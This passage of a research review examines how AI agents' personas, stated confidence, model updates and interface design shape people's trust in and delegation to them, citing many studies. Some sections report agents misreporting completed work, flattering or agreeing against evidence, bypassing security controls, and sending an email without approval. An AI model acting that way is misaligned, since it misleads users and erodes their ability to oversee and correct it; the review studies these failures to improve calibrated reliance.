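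This average combines two different patterns. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, reanalysed the data and found that 67% of estimates didn't change after feedback. The rest changed by about as much as Bayes' rule implied. Some people may have changed their minds slightly without bothering to move the slider. But on average, people who never moved it in 30 rounds started and finished about 30 points from the agent's true accuracy, while everyone else went from about 30 points away to 21.

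These beliefs predicted whether people delegated. When someone's estimate rose from 50% to 80%, their odds of letting the agent answer were about 70% higher. Among people with the same estimate, those who were more confident in themselves delegated less.

Biswas and colleagues conclude that whether people delegate depends mainly on how accurate they believe the agent is, rather than how accurate it actually is. This is plausible, since users can respond only to what they have noticed. But the researchers don't report a direct comparison of how believed and actual accuracy affect delegation. Each level of accuracy also occurred in only one task, so the effect of accuracy would be hard to separate from that of the task.

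### When the model changes

A company can replace the model behind an agent every few months while keeping the same name and voice. What users learned about the old model may not apply to the new one, and they can't tell from the persona that the model has changed.

*How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* (Strickland, Farrell and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed three experiments in which 240 students classified ships with an automated aid. The aid's reliability changed without warning, for example from 95% to 55%. Students saw the correct answer after each classification and estimated how likely the aid was to be right next time. Their estimates moved towards the aid's new reliability but never fully caught up.

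In the model that best fitted most of the data, people keep two running estimates of accuracy, one slow and one fast. After each result, the slow estimate typically moves about 3% of the way towards it (100% for a right answer, 0% for a wrong one), and the fast estimate about 35%. People go by the slow estimate unless the two differ by more than about 30 points, a gap that suggests something has changed.

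Suppose the user's slow and fast estimates both start at 90%, and the aid makes two mistakes in a row. After the first mistake, the user still relies on the slow estimate, which is now 87%. After the second, the slow estimate is 85% and the fast one is 38%, so the user switches to the fast one. A right answer then narrows the gap, and the user returns to 85%. People can therefore overreact to a run of errors and still learn too slowly about a lasting change.

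If each result closes 3% of the remaining gap, it takes about 23 results to close half the gap after a change. A user who gives an agent two contracts a week would need nearly three months, even if they learned each outcome immediately. By then the company may have replaced the AI model again. Some people don't adjust at all. In one condition, where the aid's reliability dropped from 90% to 70% for a while and then recovered, a statistical model with no learning best described 47% of the students whose data clearly favoured one model.

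Even an improvement in an agent can lead users to make mistakes. In Zhou and colleagues' trivia game, players still made some bad decisions after the overconfident agent's wording became reliable. Similarly, someone who learned that an agent was bad at arithmetic may keep doing their own calculations long after a new model has fixed the problem.

*A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) uses the term "update opacity" for cases where users can't tell how a model's reasoning has changed. It argues that this slows relearning, and notes that an update may not improve every kind of answer. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites research in which users often kept trusting a system after an update made it worse, and a study in which simply telling users about an update helped to repair trust after failures. Such a notice would be more useful if it named the tasks on which the new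 model does better or worse, because users could then adjust their trust task by task.

### Which everyday uses allow correction

People correct their trust best when they use an unchanging agent for many similar tasks and quickly learn how well it did. Few everyday uses meet all of these conditions.

| Use | When the user learns whether the agent was right | Main obstacle to learning |
|---|---|---|
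| Writing code with good tests | Within minutes | Tests can miss serious flaws |
| Booking a restaurant | Within days | Too few bookings |
| Preparing a tax return | Months later, if at all | One return a year, probably with a different model each time |
| Career, diet or investment advice | Months or years later | Many other things affect the outcome |
| Relationship advice | Often never | No clear right answer |

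Coding comes closest to letting people correct their trust with experience, but they can miss serious flaws in code that runs, as they did in Ma and colleagues' study. According to Jones and colleagues, people also have trouble spotting errors because they mostly ask AI about things they don't already know.

Studies of longer use suggest that trust often grows over time. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) describes a field study by Patricia Kahr and colleagues in which logistics professionals came to trust an AI system more although they recognised its imperfections. That may have been sensible if the system was useful overall. A three-wave study, *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026), is more concerning. Participants' confidence in AI-assisted solutions to one complex problem rose from 64% to 94%, without a matching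 improvement in their ability to solve such problems themselves. The study could not show that using AI caused the gap, but people who can't check a solution are unlikely to learn when their confidence is misplaced.

Under-reliance may be even harder to correct. In Biswas and colleagues' experiment, people saw whether the agent's answer was right for every question, including those they answered themselves. In ordinary use, people get no such feedback on tasks they do themselves. They could get some by occasionally giving the agent a low-stakes task and checking the result, but a user who thinks the agent is useless has little reason to try.

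## Do the same cues affect handing over a whole task?

Names and faces have had small or inconsistent effects in the few experiments where people could let an agent act for them. Most research on personas tests advice, which users can read before they accept it. Someone who lets an agent book a flight has to decide before seeing the result. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) cites an Anthropic analysis in which the share of interactions where users delegated a task to Claude rose from 27% in January 2025 to 39% in August 2025. These figures don't show how many of those users approved the agent's steps along the way.

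### What changes when there is no output to inspect

Someone who delegates has only their prior opinion of the agent to go by, so a persona could matter more for delegation than for advice. But people may pay less attention to an agent's manner when a mistake would be hard to undo.

Whole tasks go wrong more often than single answers. An agent that makes a mistake in one of every 50 steps, on average, will finish a 30-step task without a mistake only about 55% of the time, if its mistakes are independent and it doesn't correct them. A user who has seen it answer 50 questions with one error has good reason to trust its next answer, but much less reason to let it plan and book a trip.

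A failure does more harm when the user can't reverse it. In the earlier delegation example, the user lost 300 if the agent failed, and delegating was worthwhile if the agent succeeded at least 85% of the time. If the user could cancel a bad booking and lose only 60, the threshold would fall to 70% (0.95 − 40/160).

Delegation also raises a question of permission. A user may completely trust an agent's ability to write emails and still want to decide which ones are sent in their name, and to whom.

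### How often agents complete whole tasks

METR, which evaluates AI models, estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR put this at up to 27 hours for public models on tasks with checkable answers. A 50% success rate is too low for most unchecked delegation. Models succeed more often on shorter tasks, so a user who needs an 85% success rate would need to delegate tasks much shorter than 27 hours.

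The Remote Labor Index measures how often agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort. Suppose a client had a 95% chance of completing such a project alone, and would lose only the reward if the agent failed. Delegating without checking the work would be worthwhile only if the effort saved was worth at least 54% of the reward (0.95 − 0.413). However, clients can usually inspect a finished design or report and reject a bad one.

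Anthropic's figure for another of its models, Claude Opus 5.5, was roughly half as high, at about 21%. Both models are called Claude, so a user who knows only that name can't tell which success rate to expect.

Users' impressions of agents can also quickly become too low. METR estimates that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, or tenfold in a year. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. Someone who gave up on agents then may now be doing work that an agent could do well.

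### Names and explanations

*Humanization of Virtual Assistants and Delegation Choices* (Yang, Palma and Drichoutis, 2023) tested whether an assistant's name affects delegation, using a game with a known best choice. The 660 participants looked for prizes among 35 cards. Three cards paid 10, 24 and 40 tokens, and the rest paid nothing. Players could always see the 10-token card. To find the other two prizes, they could pay to search themselves or let an assistant search for free, but the assistant always took the 24-token card if it succeeded and the 10-token card if it failed.

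A player who searched with a chance of success E paid 25E² tokens, so the expected payoff was

40E + 10(1 − E) − 25E²

This peaks at 19 tokens when E = 0.6. Delegating to an assistant with success rate e earned the player an average of 10 + 14e tokens, so it was the better choice when e was above 9/14, or about 64%. Everyone played ten rounds with a poor assistant (60% success rate, worth 18.4 tokens) and ten with a good one (80%, worth 21.2 tokens).

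The researchers told some players that the assistant was virtual and others that it was a person. In each case, the assistant was unnamed, called "Jennifer" or called "Charles". The table shows how often players delegated to the virtual assistants.

| Virtual assistant | Poor assistant (best choice: never delegate) | Good assistant (best choice: always delegate) |
|---|---|---|
| No name | 62.5% | 74.1% |
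| "Jennifer" | 62.4% | 69.6% |
| "Charles" | 57.7% | 67.7% |

People relied too much on the poor assistant and too little on the good one, whatever the assistant's name. Over-relying on the poor assistant may have been a sensible way to avoid risk. A player who searched alone at the best level ended up with either 31 tokens or 1, while a player who used the poor assistant ended up with 24 or 10, with the same odds. Using it meant giving up 0.6 tokens on average to avoid ending up with 1. Refusing the good assistant is harder to defend, because using it earned 2.2 more tokens on average than searching alone and was also safer.

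Players delegated the most to the good assistant when it had no name, but this difference wasn't statistically significant in regressions that allowed for repeated choices by the same person. Names seemed to make women delegate less to the poor virtual assistant, by 11 percentage points for "Jennifer" and 13 for "Charles", though only the result for "Charles" was significant at the 5% level. Names had no significant effect on men. Dividing the results by players' gender, assistant quality and name gives eight comparisons for virtual assistants, so one significant result could easily be due to chance.

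Players delegated slightly more to virtual assistants than to identical ones described as human (61% against 56% for the poor assistant, and 70% against 67% for the good one), so making an assistant seem more human isn't an obvious way to increase delegation. But these assistants didn't converse with players, and a voice or a friendly manner might have a larger effect than a name.

Explanations may change how people react to humanlike cues. Deng, Li and Zhang (2024), in *Delegation of Purchasing Tasks*, registered a plan for an experiment with four groups. Each group would use a shopping agent with explanations, a male or female persona, both or neither, and then play a trust game with it. Li and colleagues reported results at the CHI conference in 2026. Among 900 people online, humanlike cues lowered trust in an agent that explained itself, but among 57 people in a laboratory, the agent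 with both features scored highest.

The online result deserves more weight because the four laboratory groups, if equal in size, would have had only about 14 people each. It also suggests that a humanlike persona can reduce the benefit of an explanation. In *Please Take Over*, a working paper, real estate agents were more willing to let an AI value apartments when the AI was explainable. None of these results shows whether the extra trust or delegation was deserved.

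### Writing with a humanlike AI

Humanlike design did increase reliance in *The role of perceived anthropomorphism and anthropomorphic design elements*, which combines a survey of 1,007 people with an experiment on 397. In the survey, people who saw AI systems as more trustworthy and humanlike were more willing to delegate writing to them, but perceived intelligence made no difference.

In the experiment, participants wrote personal and professional texts with AI systems that varied in how humanlike they were. People prompted the more humanlike systems more often and used more of their text, particularly in professional writing. They also rated these systems as more trustworthy and more intelligent. This fits the earlier suggestion that humanlike cues affect reliance when they make an agent seem better at the task.

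Participants could read the AI's text before using it, so this was mostly adoption, though someone who accepts whole paragraphs with little reading is close to delegating. Participants also tended to underestimate how much of the finished text came from the AI, especially in professional tasks and with the humanlike version. Writers who think they wrote most of a report have less reason to check the parts they didn't write. The researchers didn't establish whether people used too much of the AI's text, and using more of it was a good decision if it was better than what they would have written.

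### Performance against social cues

Sun (2023), in *Delegation to Virtual Agents in Critical Scenarios*, concludes from a series of small studies that people base decisions to delegate important tasks mainly on performance. In a survey of 80 people, the most important factor early in an interaction was whether the agent gave useful and sufficient information. In an experiment with 75 people, an agent's ability to infer what others believe had no consistent effect on delegation. People who performed better themselves were less inclined to delegate, as the delegation rule implies they should be.

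Appearance mattered in one of the surveys, where 100 people ranked types of agent and preferred humans and humanoids to animals, objects and symbols. But ranking options side by side draws attention to their looks, and people may not delegate more to the agent they prefer to look at.

The evidence that rapport matters little is especially weak. Sun compared an agent that tried to build rapport with one that avoided it, but tested only 15 people, seven or eight per group. An experiment that small can reliably detect only a very large effect. The studies support the claim that performance matters, but they don't establish how much a warm manner adds.

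### Agents known only by a nickname

A trivia tournament shows how people delegate when an agent has almost no persona. For *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) recruited 23 experienced players in nine teams, who chose their AI teammates from 16 agents. At first, players knew the agents only by nicknames such as "RodeRunner" and "Magicarp", but they learned more by watching the agents play.

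The tournament included both kinds of reliance. On "tossup" questions, an agent could buzz in and answer without anyone's approval. A wrong answer eliminated the whole team from that question and usually lost it points. Teams could mute an agent between questions, which stopped it from buzzing for the rest of the game. On "bonus" questions, the team gave its own answer, saw two agents' answers with explanations and confidence scores, and then made a final choice. The researchers recorded 387 tossup decisions and 1,440 bonus decisions.

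One team muted an agent after it buzzed in and answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence on a question whose answer was Christ. Muted agents still gave suggestions on the bonus questions, so a team could refuse to let an agent act and still use its advice.

Eight of the nine teams scored more by muting agents than they would have by leaving them active. These teams got 79% of the points they could have gained by muting perfectly. The ninth, a strong team, muted too much and lost the benefit of its agents' correct answers.

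The timing was much less impressive. Only 9% of mutings came at the best moment, while 73% came too late, often after the agent had already lost points. The other 18% came too early, by almost ten questions on average. Over-reliance was therefore more common, but each case of under-reliance lasted longer. The standard was also impossibly high, since perfect timing required knowing which questions the agent would get wrong. (The paper also gives an overall average of 3.4 questions too early, which doesn't fit these figures.)

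Teams did much better when they could see the answers first. Their own first answers to bonus questions were right 43% of the time, and their final answers were right 82% of the time. They missed a correct AI answer in 3.9% of opportunities and gave up a correct answer of their own in 1.7%. These rates aren't directly comparable with the muting figures, but they suggest expert players found it easier to judge an answer than to predict when an agent would fail.

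When people and agents disagreed, players who relied on stated confidence to choose an answer were right 52% of the time, about the same as chance. Players cited confidence in only about 2% of decisions. Agreement influenced them far more. If one agent supported the team's wrong answer, the team failed to adopt an available correct answer about 61% of the time, according to the published version of the paper. An agent that tends to agree with its user could also keep the user from adopting a correct answer.

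Teams tended to choose the agents that performed better. The correlation between how highly teams ranked the agents and how many points the agents earned was 0.76 in person and 0.57 online, though the online figure wasn't statistically significant with only eight agents. People can therefore learn which agents to use without elaborate personas, if they see results immediately. The researchers didn't vary the agents' personas, so the tournament can't show whether more elaborate ones would have made these choices worse.

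### When an agent does more than the user wanted

Users may object to an agent's actions even when it carries them out well. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) asked 20 computer science students to complete five tasks with OpenClaw, an agent that can read and write files, run commands and send messages. The students rated each task on five-point scales.

| Task | How successful the agent was | Trust | Wish for the agent to ask first |
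|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internships | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan two days of work | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check an assignment before submission | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

All 20 students mentioned that the agent had sent the email without asking. One had told it to send the email once it was written, but still expected a chance to review it. Pochampally and colleagues call this "delegation regret", meaning that users regret what the agent did on their behalf even if they think it did the job well.

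They argue that people withdraw trust when an action is irreversible and visible to others, not simply when the stakes are high. Submitting the wrong assignment could have had serious consequences, but the agent only checked the files and left the submission to the student. However, students also thought the agent had done worst on the email. That could explain part of the fall in trust, but probably not their wish to approve the agent's action, which was about two points higher for the email than for any other task.

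*When Interfaces “Act for You”*, an eye-tracking experiment with 72 people, found a similar trade-off in shopping. An assistant that acted on users' behalf finished sooner, but users trusted it less, felt less in control and were more likely to override it. Showing them what the assistant was about to do, and why, reduced the loss of trust and control.

Users can inspect an agent's plan before it acts, but a plan can mislead them just as an answer can. In 2025, Gaole He and colleagues had 248 people use an agent for everyday tasks such as booking flights and making payments. The quality of the agent's plan and the user's involvement in carrying it out affected both trust and results. People could easily misjudge an agent whose plan sounded plausible but contained subtle errors.

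### What users notice afterwards

Once an agent has finished, its own report may be the only thing the user reads. The agent's manner also matters here, because a confident "all done" can discourage the user from checking. Mittal and colleagues collected 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents and found 6,623 descriptions of agents handling a task in a way the user didn't want. In about 10% of these, the agent misreported what it had done. One user found that an agent had left one of 15 files unchanged despite reporting otherwise.

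Most complaints had little to do with persona. The largest category was agents that kept running without making progress (15%), followed by agents that ignored explicit instructions (13%). Overconfidence, flattery, excessive agreement and overly generous self-assessment together made up about 7%.

These shares reflect what people choose to post, which can differ greatly from what they experience. So the researchers also showed written examples of failures to 73 frequent users of agents, with 14 to 17 people rating each type of failure. Fifteen of 17 had encountered an agent that agreed with them against the evidence, and 13 of 16 had encountered excessive flattery or apology. Only 5 of 17 had seen an agent bypass a security control, and 1 of 14 had seen one expose private information.

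Participants tended to expect more serious failures to be harder to notice (the rank correlation between seriousness and noticeability was −0.61). Users may therefore judge an agent largely by its manner, which they can see, and fail to notice when a polite agent oversteps its permissions. An irritating agent could also put them off even if it respects every limit they set.

People who had experienced a failure rated it as less serious and were more willing to delegate again than people who had only read about it. This may be because they had learned how to deal with it. But the study recruited people who still delegate often, so it would have missed anyone who stopped using agents after a bad experience.

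Agents can also ask for permission too often. This accounted for 1.2% of the Reddit complaints, compared with 4.2% for agents that took consequential actions without asking. Participants rated unnecessary questions as one of the least serious failures. But a user who has to approve every step saves little effort by delegating.

### What people want to keep for themselves

Refusing to delegate isn't always under-reliance, since people may value doing a task themselves. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI. Each person read descriptions of nine tasks, each from a different area of life, and rated how much of each task they would want an AI to do, from 0 (none) to 4 (all).

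People wanted the most automation for travel (an average of 2.40) and communication (2.37), and the least for mental health and emotional support (1.51). Across all tasks, they chose complete automation 15% of the time and no automation 16%. Each additional point of trust in the agent on a five-point scale was associated with 0.47 points more desired automation, after adjusting for other factors. The survey described agents without giving them a persona, and people didn't actually hand over any tasks.

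People who worried that automation would make their lives less exciting or fulfilling wanted less automation. The delegation rule can include this by treating the effort of a task as a benefit. Suppose the user in the earlier example enjoys the work, so that doing it is worth 20 to them instead of -40. The threshold rises from 85% to 0.95 + 20/400, or 100%, so using even an agent that never failed would be no better for them than doing the task themselves.

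Many people in the survey wanted an agent to do much of the work while they kept some control. One wanted it to find appointment times but "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". Wheeler and colleagues emphasise this arrangement, although only 8.8% of the written answers included an explicit request for review, approval or the final decision. The students who had just watched an agent send an email were much keener on review, and 15 of the 20 asked for better previews. This may be because people don't think to ask for approval until an agent has acted without it.

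Some tasks lose part of their value when someone else does them. *Delegating (or not) to machines* (Raveendhran, Jago and colleagues, 2027) reports four preregistered studies with 2,507 people, in which leaders were reluctant to let an AI assistant talk to employees for them. They were more willing to use a human assistant, and most reluctant to use AI for sensitive subjects. The most consistent reason was that leaders thought they should show employees that they care. Wanting to keep control of the conversation mattered only in some situations.

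A warmer persona might not overcome this reluctance. An assistant could write a kinder message than a busy manager would, but the employee might still conclude that the manager hadn't made the effort. For routine operational matters, where showing care matters less, the manager may lose time by refusing a reliable assistant.

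## Which persona choices bring delegation closest to actual reliability?

The best-supported choice is to have the agent express less confidence when it is likely to be wrong. In two small trials, this led people to accept far fewer wrong answers and only slightly fewer right ones. General warnings tend to make people accept fewer answers, whether right or wrong, while clarifying questions make them accept more of both.

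A remedy for over-reliance should reduce acceptance of wrong output more than acceptance of right output, and a remedy for under-reliance should increase acceptance of right output more than acceptance of wrong output. This test suits trivia and invoices better than career advice because, as Ibrahim and colleagues point out, a language model's output can also be partly correct or a matter of opinion.

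### Setting confidence by task

Suppose an agent handles 100 invoices and 100 contracts, and gets 90% of the invoices right but only 50% of the contracts. As in the earlier delegation example, doing a task alone is worth 40, and delegating is worthwhile only if the agent succeeds at least 85% of the time. The user believes whatever success rate the agent states.

| Stated confidence | Tasks the user delegates | Errors accepted (of 60) | Good answers lost (of 140) | Average value per task |
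|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% for everything | Invoices and contracts | 60 | 0 | −20 |
| 70% for everything | None | 0 | 140 | 40 |
| 90% for invoices, 50% for contracts | Invoices | 10 | 50 | 50 |

The agent in the second row states its average accuracy correctly, since it gets 140 of 200 tasks right, but the user gains nothing because 70% is too low for either task. Setting confidence by task removes 83% of the errors in the first row but loses 36% of the good answers, so it passes the test.

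The user still loses 50 correct contracts, because a figure for contracts in general doesn't show which ones the agent got right. To recover those, the user would need a confidence figure for each contract, and many models are poor at estimating that. A figure for each kind of task is easier to provide, because a company can test the agent and publish the results even if the model's own confidence is unreliable. The company would have to repeat the tests whenever it changed the model.

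### Training a model to sound as sure as it should

In *LACIE*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) trained language models to account for how a listener would react to their answers. They had a model write ten responses to each of 10,000 trivia questions. A second model played the listener and estimated how likely it was to accept each response. They deleted the answer itself from each response, so the listener had to judge mainly by wording and tone.

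They then trained the first model to favor right answers that the listener accepted and wrong answers that it rejected, ranking the two equally. A rejected right answer ranked lower, and an accepted wrong answer ranked lowest.

Five people judged answers that one of the models gave before and after this training, without knowing which version each answer came from. The researchers left out questions the judges already knew the answer to.

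| Model | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31 of 37 (84%) | 32 of 42 (76%) |
| After training | 30 of 37 (81%) | 17 of 41 (41%) |

This clearly passes, though the study used only five judges and a small model from 2023. Some of the improvement probably came from the model declining to answer more often. In automated tests, it declined about 25% of questions after training, up from 1% before. It seems to have declined the right ones, because the original model was much less accurate than usual on them.

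The training also unintentionally changed the model's manner. When asked which month Pearl Harbor was attacked, it answered December, stated 100% confidence, and gave the explanation "Pearl Harbor. Duh." Stengel-Eskin and colleagues warn that users may find this annoying, and leave training for both calibration and politeness to future work.

A more recent method aims for faithful confidence, meaning that the confidence a model expresses matches how consistently it gives the same answer when asked repeatedly. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, had models attach a confidence score to each sentence and rewarded scores that closely matched this consistency. They also rewarded correct answers, so that a model couldn't do well just by accurately reporting low confidence.

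The new step was to ask the model how well it thought its scores matched. If an answer was more faithful than average, the researchers multiplied that part of its reward by 1 + Z, where

Z = 1 − (predicted match − actual match)²

A model that predicts a match of 0.6 when the actual match is 0.8 has Z = 0.96, and a perfect prediction gives Z = 1. Another language model then rewrote the numbers as hedges suited to the audience, so a company can change the agent's tone without retraining the first model.

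This raised Llama 3.1 8B's average score from 0.60 to 0.84 and Qwen3 8B's from 0.54 to 0.83, where 1 is perfect faithfulness. Turning the numbers into words barely changed the scores. GPT-5 scored 0.61, even with a prompt designed to help. Human raters strongly preferred the new hedges to those from an earlier training method, finding them more natural and helpful. But Liu and colleagues didn't test whether people relied on the right answers.

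Confidence scores can be more faithful without being a better guide to accuracy. Llama's scores were less faithful after ordinary reinforcement learning without the extra step, but its internal confidence tracked its accuracy more closely (a Brier score of 0.20, against 0.26 with the step, where lower is better).

### Hedges that point to the wrong answers

*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) tested what happens when a model hedges according to its own uncertainty. The study used recordings of a puzzle in which a person describes a piece, such as "the pink spiral piece", and the AI chooses one to place from 24 similar pieces. The person can't see which piece the AI placed and has to rely on its message. The AI had chosen the right piece in only 36% of the moves the researchers selected.

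The 210 participants watched the recordings and decided whether they would accept each move. Some read the AI's original messages, which were often vague and sometimes just repeated the instruction. Others also read a precise description of the piece it had placed. In two further groups, the description sometimes came with a hedge. One group saw hedges on about half of the wrong moves, which the researchers identified using the correct answers. The other saw hedges wherever GPT-4.1's uncertainty was high.

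| Message | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 79% | 78% |
| With a description | 79% | 57% |
| With a description, and hedges on wrong moves | 74% | 36% |
| With a description, and hedges when the model was unsure | 60% | 50% |

The description alone prevented many errors without reducing right moves. Adding hedges on wrong moves prevented about as many more but reduced right moves by 5 points. Hedges based on the model's own uncertainty fail the test because, compared with the description alone, they reduced right moves by 19 points and wrong moves by only 7.

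These hedges failed because the model's uncertainty was no better than chance at separating right moves from wrong ones. Its uncertainty was somewhat more accurate across the whole set of recordings (0.65, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), so the hedges might do less harm on easier puzzles. A company can copy the description, which only requires the agent to report accurately what it did, but not the successful hedges, which require knowing in advance which answers are wrong.

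### Disclaimers, highlighting and hints

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) compared a disclaimer like the one on most chatbots, which warns that they can make mistakes, with two other remedies. Its 400 participants answered logic questions from an American law school admission test and estimated how many beans were in a jar, first alone and then again after seeing advice from GPT-4o. One group saw plain advice. The others saw a disclaimer, highlighting on the words where the model's uncertainty was highest, or an "implicit answer" that gave guidance and left them to work out the conclusion.

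The remedies reduced over-reliance, but mostly by making people rely less on advice in general, so they also rejected more good advice. Only the disclaimer improved appropriate reliance, and only on the logic questions. Highlighting changed reliance the least and made people think worse of the advice. In some conditions, people became more confident after wrongly accepting or rejecting advice than after deciding correctly.

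The implicit answer helped people keep their own correct answers in both tasks, but made them significantly slower. That could suit a student, who benefits from doing the reasoning. Someone who delegates a task wants to avoid doing it, and an agent that offers only hints would leave them with much of the work.

### Sources and visible contradictions

Clickable sources match people's reliance to a model's accuracy better than explanations do. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked 308 people difficult factual questions and showed them a model's answers, some right and some wrong. Some answers included an explanation, sources, or both. Explanations made people rely more on right and wrong answers alike, while sources made them rely more on right answers and less on wrong ones.

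Explanations raised reliance on right answers more than sources did, which is a reason for agents to explain their answers when users rely on them too little. But language models explain their answers by default, so the fluent paragraphs most agents produce contribute to over-reliance. Sources also have to be real and relevant. Other researchers have found that chatbots invent references, and a user who doesn't click on a false one may take it as a sign of quality.

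People relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. This evidence is weaker because the contradictions occurred naturally in only 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers. Contradictions didn't signal errors in the experiment with companion and tool videos. Where they do, an interface could highlight them, and an agent that removed them to sound more polished would deprive users of a useful warning.

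### Clarifying questions

An agent that asks what the user wants before answering seems attentive, and the user's reply can improve its answer. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested how such questions affect which responses people accept. The 180 participants made everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock, that had to meet a list of firm requirements. For half of them, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences. Each participant saw one response that met all the requirements and two that each broke one.

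After answering questions, people accepted 76% of the correct responses without changes, compared with 61% when there were no questions. They also accepted more of the faulty responses (52% against 39%). The two increases are almost equal, at 15 and 13 points, so the questions made people more willing to accept responses in general. Some of the increase for correct responses was justified, because the questions let the assistant match people's preferences.

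Participants spent about 55 seconds reading each response after answering questions, compared with 81 seconds when they hadn't answered any. They were also more likely to accept a response with an error if the error was in a part the questions had covered (60%) than if it was elsewhere (43%). As an example of an error elsewhere, the assistant might ask whether someone wanted to install a lock themselves and respect that choice, but recommend a lock that would arrive in two weeks when the deadline was one. People seem to have assumed that if the assistant had asked about installation, it had got that part right.

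Their general trust in the assistant didn't change, so a questionnaire wouldn't have revealed the problem. It might help if the agent repeated each requirement beside the part of the answer meant to meet it, which would put "two weeks" next to "one week", but Zheng and colleagues didn't test this.

### Changing manner when trust is too high or too low

Srinivasan and Thomason (2025), in *Adjust for Trust*, tested an AI that adapts to how much people trust it. Participants made 30 decisions with AI advice. They learned the right answer after each one and rated their trust from 0 to 10. In the first study, doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise.

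The researchers then had the AI explain why it might be right whenever trust fell below 5, and why it might be wrong whenever trust rose above 8. The table covers 60 people who answered science questions with a real language model, Llama 3.1 8B, and includes only cases where their first answer differed from the model's.

| Outcome | AI behaves the same throughout | AI adapts to trust |
|---|---|---|
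| Right advice rejected when trust was low | 65% | 44% |
| Wrong advice accepted when trust was high | 56% | 42% |
| Correct final decisions when trust was low or high | 58% | 68% |

The total of the two kinds of error also fell, so the drop in one wasn't just offset by a rise in the other. In the experiments with a simulated AI, giving an explanation every time helped less than giving one only when trust was low, and it made doctors' decisions worse.

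A simpler change, making people wait ten seconds before deciding, reduced over-reliance when trust was high. Another, showing "The AI is thinking..." for ten seconds, didn't help when trust was low. The AI was doing no extra thinking, so the message gave people no good reason to rely on it more.

Part of the explanations' benefit may also come from waiting, because people had to wait 15 seconds before they could act on a supporting explanation. The comparison isn't fully randomized, because it uses only moments of high or low trust, and an AI that adapts can change which people reach those moments.

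The larger obstacle is that real users don't rate their trust after every answer. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer trust from the record of right and wrong answers, but their best estimate correlated only 0.51 with people's own ratings. High trust can also be justified, and if an agent were nearly always right, raising doubts whenever someone trusted it would lead people to rely on it too little. The agent would therefore need to compare the user's trust with its own record on that task.

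### Explanations and approval for agents that act

An agent can describe its plan beforehand, stop for approval along the way, or report what it did. Jang and Sundar (2026), in *Less Interaction But More Explanation*, propose that it explain the steps it took, what it was unsure of or assumed, and how any sub-agents divided the work and settled disagreements. The explanation about sub-agents matters because a user who learns that three agents agreed may take this as confirmation, even if all three run on the same model and share its errors.

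Jang and Sundar haven't tested these explanations, but the puzzle experiment supports the first, since a precise description of each move helped people catch errors. But Jang and Sundar note that ChatGPT's agent mode shows so many steps that users may give up reviewing them. They suggest letting users choose which explanations to see and when.

Approval also takes effort, so it is worthwhile only for some tasks. In the earlier example, a check took effort equivalent to 10 and caught 80% of errors. The table applies those figures to the agent that handles invoices and contracts.

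| Task | Delegate without checking | Delegate and check | Work alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoices (90% right) | 60 | 77 | 40 |
| Contracts (50% right) | −100 | 26 | 40 |

Checking is worthwhile for the invoices. For the contracts, it prevents most of the damage, but the user would still do better to write them alone. A company that requires approval only for the agent's worst task would therefore be adding it to a task users shouldn't delegate at all, and omitting it from the one where checking is worthwhile.

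These figures hold only if the user checks before approving. People who press the button without reading won't catch errors, and Zheng and colleagues' results suggest that an attentive agent makes this more likely. Asking the user to approve specific facts, such as the recipient and amount of a payment, may help for the same reason the description helped in the puzzle.

### Developers' rules

Developers have published rules on many of these points. In its January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic asks Claude to convey neither more nor less confidence than it has and to avoid sycophancy. Claude should encourage reliance only where the person would endorse it on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it. Companies that build on Claude can give it a different name and personality, but Claude must not deny being an AI to someone who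 sincerely asks.

The December 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI's rules for its models, ranks outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Under these rules, the model can adapt its tone to users but shouldn't change facts to please them or encourage emotional dependence at the expense of their relationships with others.

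In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its models, which it had not yet used in training. The rules that *THE Journal* describes in "Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control" mainly concern what an agent may do. An agent must accept being shut down, and must let a task fail if finishing it would require getting around a rule. Such rules limit the damage when someone delegates too much, but they don't help the person decide what to delegate.

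The evidence on these rules is indirect. None of the trials above compared people using a model trained on one of these documents with people using the same model without that training. They did test some of the behaviour that the rules call for:

| Rule | Nearest evidence on reliance |
|---|---|
| Sound as confident as the model is (Anthropic) | Hedges based on GPT-4.1's own uncertainty cost more right moves than they saved wrong ones |
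| Avoid confident wrong answers above all (OpenAI) | Training with a similar ranking nearly halved the wrong answers people accepted |
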